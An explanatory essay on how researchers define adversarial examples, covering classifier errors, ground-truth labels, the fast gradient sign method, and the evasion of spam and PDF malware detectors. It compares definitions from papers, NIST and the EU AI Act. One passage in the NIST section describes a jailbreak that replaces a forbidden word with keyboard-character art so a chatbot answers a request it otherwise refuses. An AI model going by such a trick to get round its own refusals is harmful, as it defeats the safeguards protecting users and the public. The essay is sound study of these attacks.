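# What makes an input an adversarial example, and what makes the answer to it wrong

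## Classifiers, errors and ground truth

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, researchers added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, and an image-recognition program then labelled the photograph "gibbon". Spammers do something similar when they pad a message with harmless words to get it through a filter. Computer-security researchers study such inputs because attackers can use them. Other researchers study them because a program that names most photographs correctly but fails on a near-copy of one has evidently learned something other than what people see.

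Calling a classifier's answer wrong requires a right answer to compare it with. Whether a file is a computer virus is a matter of fact, because it either does harm when someone opens it or doesn't. The right answer for a photograph usually comes from people who looked at it and wrote down a name, and people make mistakes and disagree. How far the idea of an adversarial example still makes sense despite this depends on how classifiers reach their answers and what researchers compare those answers with.

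### From input to class

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "legitimate", or the ten digits. It works on lists of numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which makes a list of 784 numbers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) represents each PDF file as a list of counts of how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in it.

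The classifier computes a score from these numbers. One score, g(x), is enough for two classes. The PDF detector labels a file "legitimate" if g(x) is below zero and "malicious" otherwise. The score at which the answer changes is the threshold. The inputs whose score is exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary, which is a line or curve when the input has two numbers and a surface in 784 dimensions when it is an MNIST digit. A classifier with more classes computes a score for each and chooses the class with the highest score, so the boundary between two classes consists of the inputs for which their scores tie for the highest.

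The simplest score is linear:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each input number xᵢ has a weight wᵢ. If a keyword has a large positive weight, each occurrence moves the score strongly towards "malicious", while a negative weight moves it away. A neural network computes many such weighted sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear function between layers, but it still outputs a set of scores.

Engineers train a classifier by collecting examples, labelling each with its class, and letting an algorithm adjust the weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the scores fit the labels worse. They then test the classifier on labelled examples kept out of training. Biggio and colleagues, for instance, took 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, split them at random into halves for training and testing, and averaged their results over five such splits.

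*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that the usual method of training and testing a classifier assumes that all the examples come independently from the same source. Under that assumption, a low error rate on the test set is good evidence about further inputs from that source. It is not good evidence about inputs from an attacker, who can use a different source and can repeatedly send a single input that works.

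### Two ways to be wrong

A detector is a classifier with one class of interest, which by convention is the "positive" one. It can make two errors. A false positive is an input that the detector assigns to the class of interest although it does not belong there; a false negative belongs there and the detector misses it. Take an invented spam filter that gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and calls it spam from 0.5 upwards. It receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are spam:

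| | Message is spam | Message is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter answers "spam"** | 90 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) |
| **Filter answers "legitimate"** | 10 (false negatives) | 882 (true negatives) |

The filter has stopped 18 of 900 legitimate messages, a false-positive rate of 2%, and let through 10 of 100 spam messages, a false-negative rate of 10%. Suppose its owner raises the threshold to 0.8, and only 75 of the spam messages and 3 of the legitimate ones score that high. The false-positive rate falls to 0.3% and the false-negative rate rises to 25%. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. Moving the threshold does not change the scores, so no threshold eliminates both errors unless every spam message scores higher than every legitimate one. Some filters also allow an uncertain result. SpamBayes, which *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods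 in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes, uses two thresholds and labels messages that score between them "unsure".

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common the class of interest is. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that makers of malware detectors often set the threshold conservatively because most files on a computer are harmless. If 100 files in a million are malicious, a false-positive rate of only 0.5% produces about 5,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct detections.

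A false-negative rate means little on its own, since a detector that called every file malicious would have no false negatives. Biggio and colleagues therefore held the false-positive rate at 0.5% and measured how the false-negative rate rose as they altered the malicious files. They also pointed out that an attacker gains little by pushing a file only just across the decision boundary, because the defender can undo the attack by shifting the threshold slightly. So their attack moves the file's score as far to the legitimate side of the boundary as the permitted changes allow.

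With many classes, the same mistake is both a false negative and a false positive. A panda labelled "gibbon" is a false negative for the class "panda" and a false positive for "gibbon".

### Ground truth and reference labels

Sorting messages into the table's columns requires somebody to know which ones really are spam. Researchers call that knowledge the ground truth, a term they borrowed from people who interpret aerial photographs.

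*On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) traces the history of "ground truth". The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example comes from an 1833 poem, where it means a fundamental truth and may follow the German *Grundwahrheit*. The technical sense appears in American intelligence documents of early 1964 about aerial reconnaissance. A footnote in one defines it as determining the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. Another, a month older, uses the term without explanation, so it was probably already current. By 1965 it had reached the open literature on remote sensing, the measurement of the earth from aircraft and satellites. An analyst who believed that a dark patch on an image was wheat could send someone to the field to look. Statisticians and computer scientists later adopted the term for whatever data they check a model against.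 Woodhouse counted about 6,000 articles using it in remote sensing since 1965 and more than 22,000 in computer science and engineering.

Remote-sensing researchers objected to the term "ground truth" early on. Williams (1972), of the US Geological Survey, called it "simplistic, meaningless, and misleading" in *Thermography*, because it implies that looking at a thing on the ground is enough to learn the truth about it. In the same year, Hoffer put the term in quotation marks in the title of *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, and remarked that mistakes in collecting the data had sometimes made the "truth" false. Woodhouse prefers "accepted reference value", a phrase from the theory of measurement for the result of whichever method people consider much less uncertain than the one being tested.

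The ground truth is whatever determines which class an input really belongs to, and that class is the input's true class. A reference label is the label that a dataset records and that testers use in place of the true class. Often nobody can check the true class directly. Most of the photographs in ImageNet, which researchers have used to compare image classifiers for more than a decade, were labelled by people who had only the photograph to go on. The labels in another collection, ObjectNet, come from how its photographs were taken, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) points out, so a label there can be right even when no viewer can recognise the object.

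The gap between label and truth is not small. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images, which researchers use for testing, and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images fit more than one listed class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of them. An earlier effort put the label error at about 20%, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), so the size of the error itself depends on who does the relabelling. On the figure of Volkov and colleagues, a classifier that always gave the true class would score no better than about 88% against the old labels, and testers would book the rest as its mistakes. Foody, in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, found the same distortion in simulations of remote-sensing studies, where flawed reference data made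 the measured accuracy differ greatly from the real one. The problem is worst where it is easiest to overlook. ImageNet-Hard is a set of images picked because classifiers fail on them, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* estimates that about 36% carry a wrong label. (The estimate leans on a single annotator for part of the set, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

Some writers conclude that the ideal behind the label is a fiction. *Position* (2026) argues that every ground truth in machine learning is the product of human decisions about what to include and how to name it, and that researchers should stop presenting it as neutral. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) reports that many researchers would rather not use the term at all, and that one of its current meanings is whatever the labellers label. Under that definition a label can never be wrong, which would mean that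 Volkov and colleagues found no errors. The argument from human decisions is weaker for some classes than for others. People decided what counts as malware, for example, but running a file can still show that they misjudged it.

When researchers alter a photograph to make an adversarial example, the result is new, so no dataset has a label for it. They generally copy the label of the original photograph, as Goodfellow describes, and assume that the change was too slight to make that label wrong.

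### How small changes add up

A linear score is the easiest way to see how a slight change to an input can change a classifier's answer. Suppose an input consists of 1,000 numbers, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and its class depends on whether the score is above or below zero. Adding 0.01 to every number with a positive weight and subtracting 0.01 from every number with a negative weight raises the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per number, or 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0 in total. An input that scored −0.4 now scores 0.6 and changes class, though each of its numbers changed by only 0.01.

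The choice of direction accounts for nearly all of the change in the score. If the signs of the changes had been random, most contributions would have cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear score has n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input may change by at most ε, the score can move by up to ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the number of inputs, provided that the weights do not shrink as inputs are added. With ten inputs, the shift in the example above would be 0.01, but a colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 inputs.

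A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but it has a close substitute. During training, the algorithm computes how the cost would respond to a small change in each weight. The same calculation can give the response to a small change in each pixel, the gradient of the cost with respect to the input. Goodfellow and colleagues kept only the sign of each entry and moved every pixel by ε in that direction:

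η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation (the change made to the original), J the cost, θ the network's weights, x the image and y its label. They called this the fast gradient sign method, which needs one pass through the network and no search.

They applied the method to a photograph that GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled "panda". They used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record. A person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon". As in the example with 1,000 weights, but on a larger scale, many imperceptible changes together increased the cost.

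"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports high error rates on altered MNIST digits for both a linear classifier and a neural network. The linear classifier, which told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, got 99% of them wrong after each pixel was changed by a quarter of the range from black to white. This change is easy to see, but the digits remain readable. On all ten digits, with the same limit, the neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

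Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes designed to mislead a classifier. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made one small network misclassify every training image with such changes, which averaged 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable, the network classified about half of them correctly.

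For a linear classifier the sum is exact. The attack also works on deep networks, but it is less certain that the sum explains why. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and took the success of such a crude method as evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at edges, so one can check whether an original image and its altered copy lie on the same piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed more edges than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the core of the linear explanation. The result does rule out the literal version, in which the network acts as a single linear function between the two images. A looser version, in which the effects of many small changes still mostly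 add up despite the edges, seems to survive.

### From spam to pandas

Spammers and the researchers who studied them had found ways to fool classifiers before anyone tried it on photographs. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam message past a linear filter. The sender misspells words typical of spam or adds words typical of ordinary mail, starting with those that have the largest weights, to keep the edits few and the message readable. Defenders responded by training filters with more even weights, which forced the spammer to alter more words.

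Nonlinear classifiers can be evaded, although for some years it seemed that they might be safe. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear PDF detector succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence about how a better attack would do. In the same year Biggio and colleagues built a better attack, which followed the gradient of the classifier's score. They only added keywords to the PDF files, since removing content can break a file. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks took more additions to evade, because their score was nearly flat around many malicious files and the attack had almost no gradient to follow. The researchers solved this by adding a second term to the attack, which drew each file towards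 known legitimate ones. They also tried both versions of the attack on a handwritten "3", with the aim of getting it classified as a "7". Without the second term, the altered image fooled the classifier but barely resembled a 7. With it, the image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

Szegedy and colleagues developed nearly the same technique for a different purpose. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what a network had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign it to another class. They expected to see the background or the shape of the object change, but the changes were almost invisible. In one set of pictures, they made a network label every image "ostrich". Many of the digit images they altered also misled networks trained on different data. They called such inputs "adversarial examples", a term that Goodfellow, a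 co-author, says he coined while helping to write the paper. The paper appeared in late 2013, some months after the one by Biggio and colleagues, although Goodfellow has a 2012 email that mentions the work. He suggests that the subject caught on when it did because, until about then, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that a contrived one was of little interest.

The attacker's task differs between the two papers. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong answer and looked for the smallest change to the input that would produce it. Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and, within that limit, made the classifier as confident as they could in the wrong answer. Much later work treated a small change as part of the definition of an adversarial example. Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception about the subject, arguing that a real attacker wants to get past the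 classifier and has no reason to change as little as possible.

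## The definitions in use and what each requires

Researchers have never settled on one definition of "adversarial example". Goodfellow acknowledged this in 2018 and added that the meaning had changed since he helped to introduce the term. Most definitions use some selection of four conditions:

- somebody made the input on purpose to cause an error;
- the input is close to an original;
- its true class is the same as the original's;
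- the model's output for it is wrong.

The altered panda meets all four requirements, so every definition covers it. The definitions differ on other inputs, such as a stop sign with stickers on it or an image of pure noise.

### Small changes to an original

Szegedy and colleagues applied the term to images that a network classified correctly until an imperceptible change made it misclassify them. They expected a good network to withstand such changes because a small perturbation cannot change what object a photograph shows. Their reasoning relies on the same-class assumption, which is that a perturbation within the limit leaves the true class unchanged.

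Their formula does not contain that assumption. For an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r lies between 0 and 1

Here f(x + r) is the network's answer for the altered image, and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The definition includes neither the true class of x + r nor an upper limit on r. Suppose the smallest change that makes a network answer "9" to a handwritten 4 is to close the top of the 4. The altered image is then a 9, and the network is right. Szegedy and colleagues could treat the network's answers as errors because r was tiny every time they tried. For the network that answered "ostrich", r averaged about 0.0065 per pixel over 64 images.

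A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples as dataset examples with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that lead to a wrong answer with high confidence. Taken strictly, this would exclude a perturbed image of a panda that the network labeled a gibbon with low confidence. The later definitions discussed here have no confidence requirement.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used the term in two ways in two 2017 papers. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has modified very slightly with the intention of causing a misclassification. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* calls adversarial examples "malicious inputs designed to fool machine learning models". A spam message that its sender wrote from scratch to get past a filter fits only the second paper's wording, because it is not a slightly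 modified version of another input.

### Inputs designed to cause a mistake

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post by Goodfellow and five co-authors, made the broader usage an explicit definition that covers any input an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". This definition keeps only one of the four conditions, purpose.

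Goodfellow later explained that he and his co-authors had deliberately not required a small change, or even an original input to change. As an example, he looked for a setting strange enough to confuse a model and photographed an apple in a mesh bag. The model gave the photograph a single tag, "material". His family could tell that the object was fruit, and their best guess was an apple. Goodfellow counts the photograph as an adversarial example, although it does not meet the definition of Szegedy and colleagues because nobody altered it.

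The definition also doesn't require the attack to succeed. Goodfellow leaves success out because otherwise every classifier would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 photographs and a classifier gets 400 of them wrong. Under Goodfellow's definition, there are 1,000 adversarial examples and the classifier's error rate on them is 40%. If the definition requires success, there are only 400, and a better classifier would reduce that number but still have an error rate of 100% on those that remained. Researchers who use the stricter definition can still report the 40%, but they have to call it the attack's success rate.

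"Mistake" is the remaining term that needs a standard. Goodfellow measures mistakes against "some absolute standard of correct behavior" and treats human labellers as an approximation to that standard, because people also fall for illusions.

In this account, small changes matter only as a way of testing. Researchers reuse the original image's label because having people label every altered image would be slow and expensive, so they need a perturbation limit that preserves the class. For this purpose, Goodfellow wants the limit to be as large as possible, because a larger limit lets researchers test the classifier on more inputs. A limit meant to keep the change invisible might be much lower.

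### Definitions with an explicit ground truth

Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, a paper with Hao Chen as co-author, proposed a defence for neural networks and gave a formal definition to go with it. Let f be the classifier and g a "ground-truth classifier" that returns people's prevailing judgement. An input x is an adversarial example if both of these hold:

f(x) ≠ g(x)

x is not in N

N is the set of inputs that occur naturally in the task, meaning with more than negligible probability. A picture of a tiger will hardly ever come up in a task of reading handwritten digits, so it is outside N. The function g can also return ⊥, an answer the classifier lacks, for inputs that are unlikely to belong to the task.

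Without the condition about N, every ordinary classifier error would count as adversarial. Meng excludes these errors because researchers already call them test errors and because finding them takes a lot of manual labelling. An altered image that someone prints and photographs again still counts as adversarial, since the natural process did not produce it.

The condition is hard to apply because nobody knows the exact probability of an image. *MagNet* therefore uses the images in standard datasets such as MNIST in place of N. Taken literally, this makes any new handwritten 7 unnatural because it isn't in the dataset, and an adversarial example if a classifier happens to misread it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether an adversarial example must resemble a normal one. Its formal definition mentions neither an original nor a distance, but an earlier passage says that adversarial examples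 are by definition visually indistinguishable from their normal counterparts.

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) avoided some of this by defining three terms separately. They write gt(i) for the true label of an input i, and they also allow the label ⊥.

- An adversarial example is an input "specifically crafted to successfully trigger a learned model to output an incorrect answer".
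- A grounded adversarial example is one that its maker created from a benign sample, an ordinary input with its own true label.
- A targeted adversarial example makes the model output one label c that the attacker chose in advance, where c ≠ gt(i). If any wrong label will do, the example is untargeted.

The first definition requires the attack to succeed, which Goodfellow advises against. The second requires an original but not a small change, so an attacker can repaint most of a photograph and the result can still meet the definition. The third compares the label the model chooses with the true label of the new input. If the attacker's changes turn a 3 into a 7, the answer "7" is correct and the attack has failed. The formula of Szegedy and colleagues does not account for such a change in the true label.

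Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat likeness as a property of the setting in which an attack takes place. They start from a list of five settings by Gilmer and colleagues, which runs from changes that nobody can see to no restriction at all. For each setting they imagine a distinguisher D, an observer with roughly human abilities who outputs 1 for inputs that seem adversarial and 0 for the rest. Adversarial inputs are indistinguishable if D outputs 1 equally often for them and for benign inputs:

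| Pr[D(x) = 1 for adversarial x] − Pr[D(x) = 1 for benign x] | = 0

This compares two whole collections, although Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply the word to single inputs. They consider exact equality unattainable in practice and call an attack stealthy if the gap shrinks at least as fast as log(n)/n, where n is the number of inputs. On this account, measured distances between images are rough substitutes for D.

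### A small distance or an unchanged property

Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, a conference talk, set out two definitions side by side. Both start from an original x and a class t that the attacker wants. The oracle definition calls x′ an adversarial example if

f(x′) = t and B(x′) = B(x)

where B(x) is the behaviour or property that matters. The other definition replaces the second condition with a limit on a measured difference Δ:

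f(x′) = t and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

Evans named the second one after Biggio, whose 2013 attack did limit the size of the change.

The distance and oracle definitions can give different verdicts on malware. Suppose someone changes a single byte of a malicious PDF file so that it no longer does any harm, and the detector now labels it "benign". The distance definition counts the file as an adversarial example even though the detector is right, while the oracle definition doesn't, because the file is no longer malicious. If an attacker instead gets the "benign" label by adding thousands of objects to the file and leaving the harmful code working, the oracle definition covers the result, but a strict distance limit excludes it.

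Evans and his colleagues Weilin Xu and Yanjun Qi had built an attack that uses the oracle definition. Their program takes a malicious PDF file and produces variants by randomly deleting parts, or by inserting or replacing parts with material from harmless files. It opens each variant in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on a virtual machine and compares its behaviour with the original's. It discards variants that have lost the malicious behaviour. Of the rest, it keeps those that the detector rates least malicious and alters them again. A single insertion was enough to evade the detector for 162 of 500 files. The program identifies malicious behaviour by the web addresses and hosts that the file tries to contact, so even this oracle checks only part of what a harmful file might do.

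For images, Evans replaced the virtual machine with human perception, which makes B much harder to compute. This may help explain why the distance definition was more popular. Evans sorted the papers at the workshop where he was speaking and found six that used the distance definition and three that used the oracle definition. (The others were not yet online or dealt with different subjects.) The two definitions agree only if small perturbations never change the real class, which Evans listed as an assumption of the distance definition. In the abstract of his talk, he argued that the prevailing definitions were unlikely to be right and might be leading researchers astray. One objection was that a distance limit restricts an attacker unnaturally.

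Evans based his picture of classifier and oracle on work by other researchers at the University of Virginia. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, criticized earlier definitions for mentioning only the classifier and omitting whatever determines the right answer. They called the omitted part the oracle and defined it as a decision process that generates ground-truth labels for a task, has finite knowledge and makes no random errors. The oracle is usually a group of people for photographs, and a machine that runs the files for PDFs.

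Their definition has three conditions. With f₁ for the classifier and f₂ for the oracle, x′ is an adversarial example made from x if

f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′)

d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂

f₂(x) = f₂(x′)

The first line requires the classifier's answer to change, and the third requires the oracle's answer to stay the same. The second line keeps a distance limit, δ₂, but applies it to distance as the oracle would measure it. The function g₂ extracts the features that the oracle uses, and d₂ compares them. For instance, people ignore the background when deciding whether an image shows a handwritten 0, so a change to many background pixels may be large when measured pixel by pixel but small under d₂.

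Wang and colleagues then argue that the third line, the same-class assumption, is usually redundant. If the oracle's answers are continuous almost everywhere, meaning that they jump only at exceptional inputs, then two inputs that are close for the oracle get the same class with probability 1. But this follows only if the limit becomes smaller near the oracle's boundary. Suppose that an oracle gives one class to scores below 0 and another to scores above 0. Its answers jump only at 0, but the scores −0.01 and 0.01 are only 0.02 apart and get different classes. With a fixed limit of 0.05, the third line is still needed to exclude this pair.

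When Evans dropped the distance condition, he removed the main link between the original and the adversarial example. His formula has no condition on purpose either. The oracle definition is therefore satisfied if x is one photograph of a panda and x′ is a different, unaltered photograph of a panda that the network happens to classify as a gibbon. The formula allows such cases even though the word "variant", which Evans uses for his PDF files, excludes them.

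### Official wordings

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on terminology in March 2025 in order to establish a common language for the subject. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, explain "adversarial example" three times in it, with different results. An early passage describes samples that are similar to the original, for example by some measure of distance, and that change the model's prediction to what the attacker wants. The chapter on evasion attacks describes samples that an attacker can move to any class at will, "often with only minimal perturbation", so a small change is now merely common. In the glossary the term means a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" once the model is in use. The glossary does not mention similarity or the attacker's choice of class. (NIST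 has since noted an error in the report, as Vassilev and colleagues' publication record shows, but it is on a page of the index of attacks.)

The differences matter within the report itself. The chapter on evasion includes untargeted attacks, in which any wrong class will do, although in its opening description the attacker chooses the class. It also covers a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made these 100 by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring, but the passage doesn't specify how small the changes were. The detector had also passed these samples to human analysts rather than misclassifying them.

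The word "misbehavior" extends the glossary entry to models that do not classify anything. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack on chatbots that replaces a forbidden word with a picture of it made of keyboard characters. The chatbot refuses the request when it contains the plain word and answers it when it contains the picture. They put the distance in meaning between the two requests at exactly zero. This is a kind of closeness condition, although the requests would not count as close if compared character by character.

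The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the provision on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in the European Union's AI Act. Paragraph 5 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The technical measures must address, where appropriate, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", followed in brackets by "adversarial examples or model evasion".

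The Act's definition is worded almost the same as the OpenAI post's and is just as broad. It requires neither an original nor a small change, and an attempt counts even if it fails. A provider could not argue that an attacker's stickers were too conspicuous to make an adversarial example. But the input must be designed to cause a mistake, so a road sign that a model misreads because snow hides it is not an adversarial example in the Act's sense. The Act's paragraph does not specify who decides what counts as a mistake.

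### The definitions compared

In the table below, "assumed" means that a definition relies on a condition without making it a separate requirement.

| Definition | Made on purpose | Close to an original | True class unchanged | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Yes, with high confidence |
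| Kurakin and colleagues, physical world | Yes | Yes | Assumed | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Meng, formal definition | No, but must not occur naturally | No | No | Yes |
| Fenaux and Kerschbaum, plain | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fenaux and Kerschbaum, grounded | Yes | Needs an original, at any distance | No | Yes |
| Fenaux and Kerschbaum, targeted | Yes | No | No | Yes, with the chosen label |
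| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes, as the oracle measures it | Yes | Output must change |
| Evans, oracle definition | No | No | Yes | Output must be t |
| Evans, distance definition | No | Yes | Assumed | Output must be t |
| Vassilev and colleagues, glossary | Must be modified | No | No | Yes, or other misbehaviour |
| European Commission, Article 15 | Yes | No | No | No |

A changed output is an error only if the classifier classified the original input correctly. If it had labeled the unaltered panda image "gibbon", a perturbation that changed the output to "panda" would satisfy Wang and colleagues' formula, even though "panda" is correct.

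Three inputs illustrate these differences. The first is the altered panda. The second is a stop sign that someone has put stickers on so that a car's classifier reads it as a different sign. The third is an image of pure noise, which an attacker found by generating random images until a digit classifier confidently classified one as an "8".

| Definition | Panda | Stop sign with stickers | Noise read as "8" |
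|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI and European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, if "8" is a mistake |
| Meng, formal definition | Yes | Yes, if such signs are rare | Yes |
| Fenaux and Kerschbaum, plain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fenaux and Kerschbaum, grounded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if people disregard the stickers | No |
| Evans, oracle definition | Yes | Yes | No |
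| Evans, distance definition | Yes | Depends on the distance | No |
| Vassilev and colleagues, glossary | Yes | Yes | No |

The altered panda image easily satisfies any condition about closeness. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that he and his colleagues changed the 32-bit numbers that the network received, and that the change was too small to affect the 8-bit image they published. The printed picture of the altered panda is therefore the same as the original photograph, and readers of the paper have not seen the numbers that the network misclassified.

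Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eykholt and colleagues misled a classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Anyone can see the stickers, so a stop sign altered this way fails the original test of imperceptibility, but it is still a stop sign and drivers still have to stop. Whether it meets a distance limit depends on how one measures distance. The stickers change few pixels, but some of those change almost as much as a pixel can, from red to white or black. The sign may therefore meet a limit on the number of altered pixels, but it will exceed a limit on the largest change in any one pixel.

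The noise image has no original, so every definition that requires one excludes it. The other definitions require a correct answer to compare with the classifier's. Those by Meng and by Fenaux and Kerschbaum provide one, because their ground truth includes the label ⊥. It is less clear how the OpenAI definition applies, since the classifier had to choose one of ten digits and none was correct. Goodfellow allows for classifiers that may refuse to answer, and for such a classifier "8" would plainly be a mistake.

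Under Meng's formal definition in *MagNet*, a classifier that cannot answer ⊥ is wrong about every noise image, whatever it outputs, and noise does not occur naturally among handwritten digits. Noise images therefore meet both conditions for an adversarial example, even if they come from a faulty scanner and no attacker is involved. The surrounding text restricts adversarial examples to inputs that an attacker generates to fool the classifier, but the formula does not include an attacker.

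## Whether an adversarial example must be made on purpose

A faulty scanner and an attacker could produce the same image. A classifier would give both copies the same answer, because it receives only the pixels. Whether both copies are adversarial examples depends on whether "adversarial" describes an input's origin or its properties.

### Two identical images

Something close to this happened with ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs to which researchers had added noise, blur and other faults. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a classifier on photographs with the collection's strongest level of random noise. The classifier got 57% right when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% right on the published copies, because JPEG compression had discarded fine detail from those files. One noisy photograph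 of a space shuttle looks almost the same to a person before and after compression, but the classifier recognised it with 99% confidence before and called it a submarine with 52% confidence after.

Suppose an attacker adjusts the pixels of the same noisy photograph until the classifier labels it "submarine", and happens to end up with exactly the file that the compression produced. Under OpenAI's definition, only the attacker's file is an adversarial example, because nobody compressed the photograph to cause a mistake. The AI Act's wording, both definitions by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, and the phrase "specifically crafted" in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's definition all give the same result.

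The formulas of Evans and of Wang and colleagues do not include purpose. If an attacker and an accident produce identical files from the same original, either both files are adversarial examples or neither is. NIST's glossary requires only that a sample be modified, so a file changed by compression can also qualify. Ford and colleagues introduce adversarial examples as "maliciously constructed inputs", but then use the term for any input close to an original that the model gets wrong, so their usage does not require purpose either.

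Meng's formula cannot separate two identical images either, since an image is or isn't in the set of natural inputs. The surrounding text restricts the term to an attacker's inputs, which would separate them. The formula suits the paper better, because MagNet is a defence that measures how far an input lies from normal examples, and a program that sees only pixels cannot detect how somebody produced them. If "adversarial" describes an input's history, no such program can be right about both submarine files.

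An engineer repairing the classifier has the same fault to fix whether or not the file that exposed it was made on purpose. Someone investigating an attack needs to know how the file was made, and purpose also belongs in the AI Act's paragraph on attacks.

### Inputs that somebody looked for

An attacker does not have to alter anything. Goodfellow simply looked for a confusing scene when he photographed the apple in a mesh bag. The model got the photograph wrong, but when he blurred it, the model answered "still life photography". Goodfellow concluded that the model could handle pictures of this general kind and that the bag had distracted it. Earlier in the lecture, he had used the same photograph to show that people with phones take unusual pictures, which models get wrong without anybody trying to fool them. If a shopper had taken the identical picture as a reminder to buy apples, it would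 not be an adversarial example under his definition.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs unchanged and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. This can work against any classifier that makes mistakes. The paper reports that users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog, did much the same. They fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without any special knowledge of machine learning.

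Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched for such photographs on a large scale. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that a confusion between any two would be a gross error, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They then downloaded photographs that people had labelled on websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and kept those that defeated ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Their figures for dragonflies show how the selection worked:

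1. They started with 81,413 photographs.
2. Two versions of ResNet-50 examined ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded it if either version recognised the dragonfly in any crop, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925.
3. They limited how often each particular confusion could appear, so that a few common ones would not dominate. This left 1,452.
4. They picked 80 clear photographs by eye.

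The complete collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. A ResNet-50 that the researchers trained from scratch got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right. Since they had selected the photographs to defeat ResNet-50, its low score is no surprise, but a network of a different design, DenseNet-121, also scored only about 2%. The researchers put the accuracy of their graduate students at about 90%. (Graduate students had memorised the classes to build the collection, so other people might do worse.)

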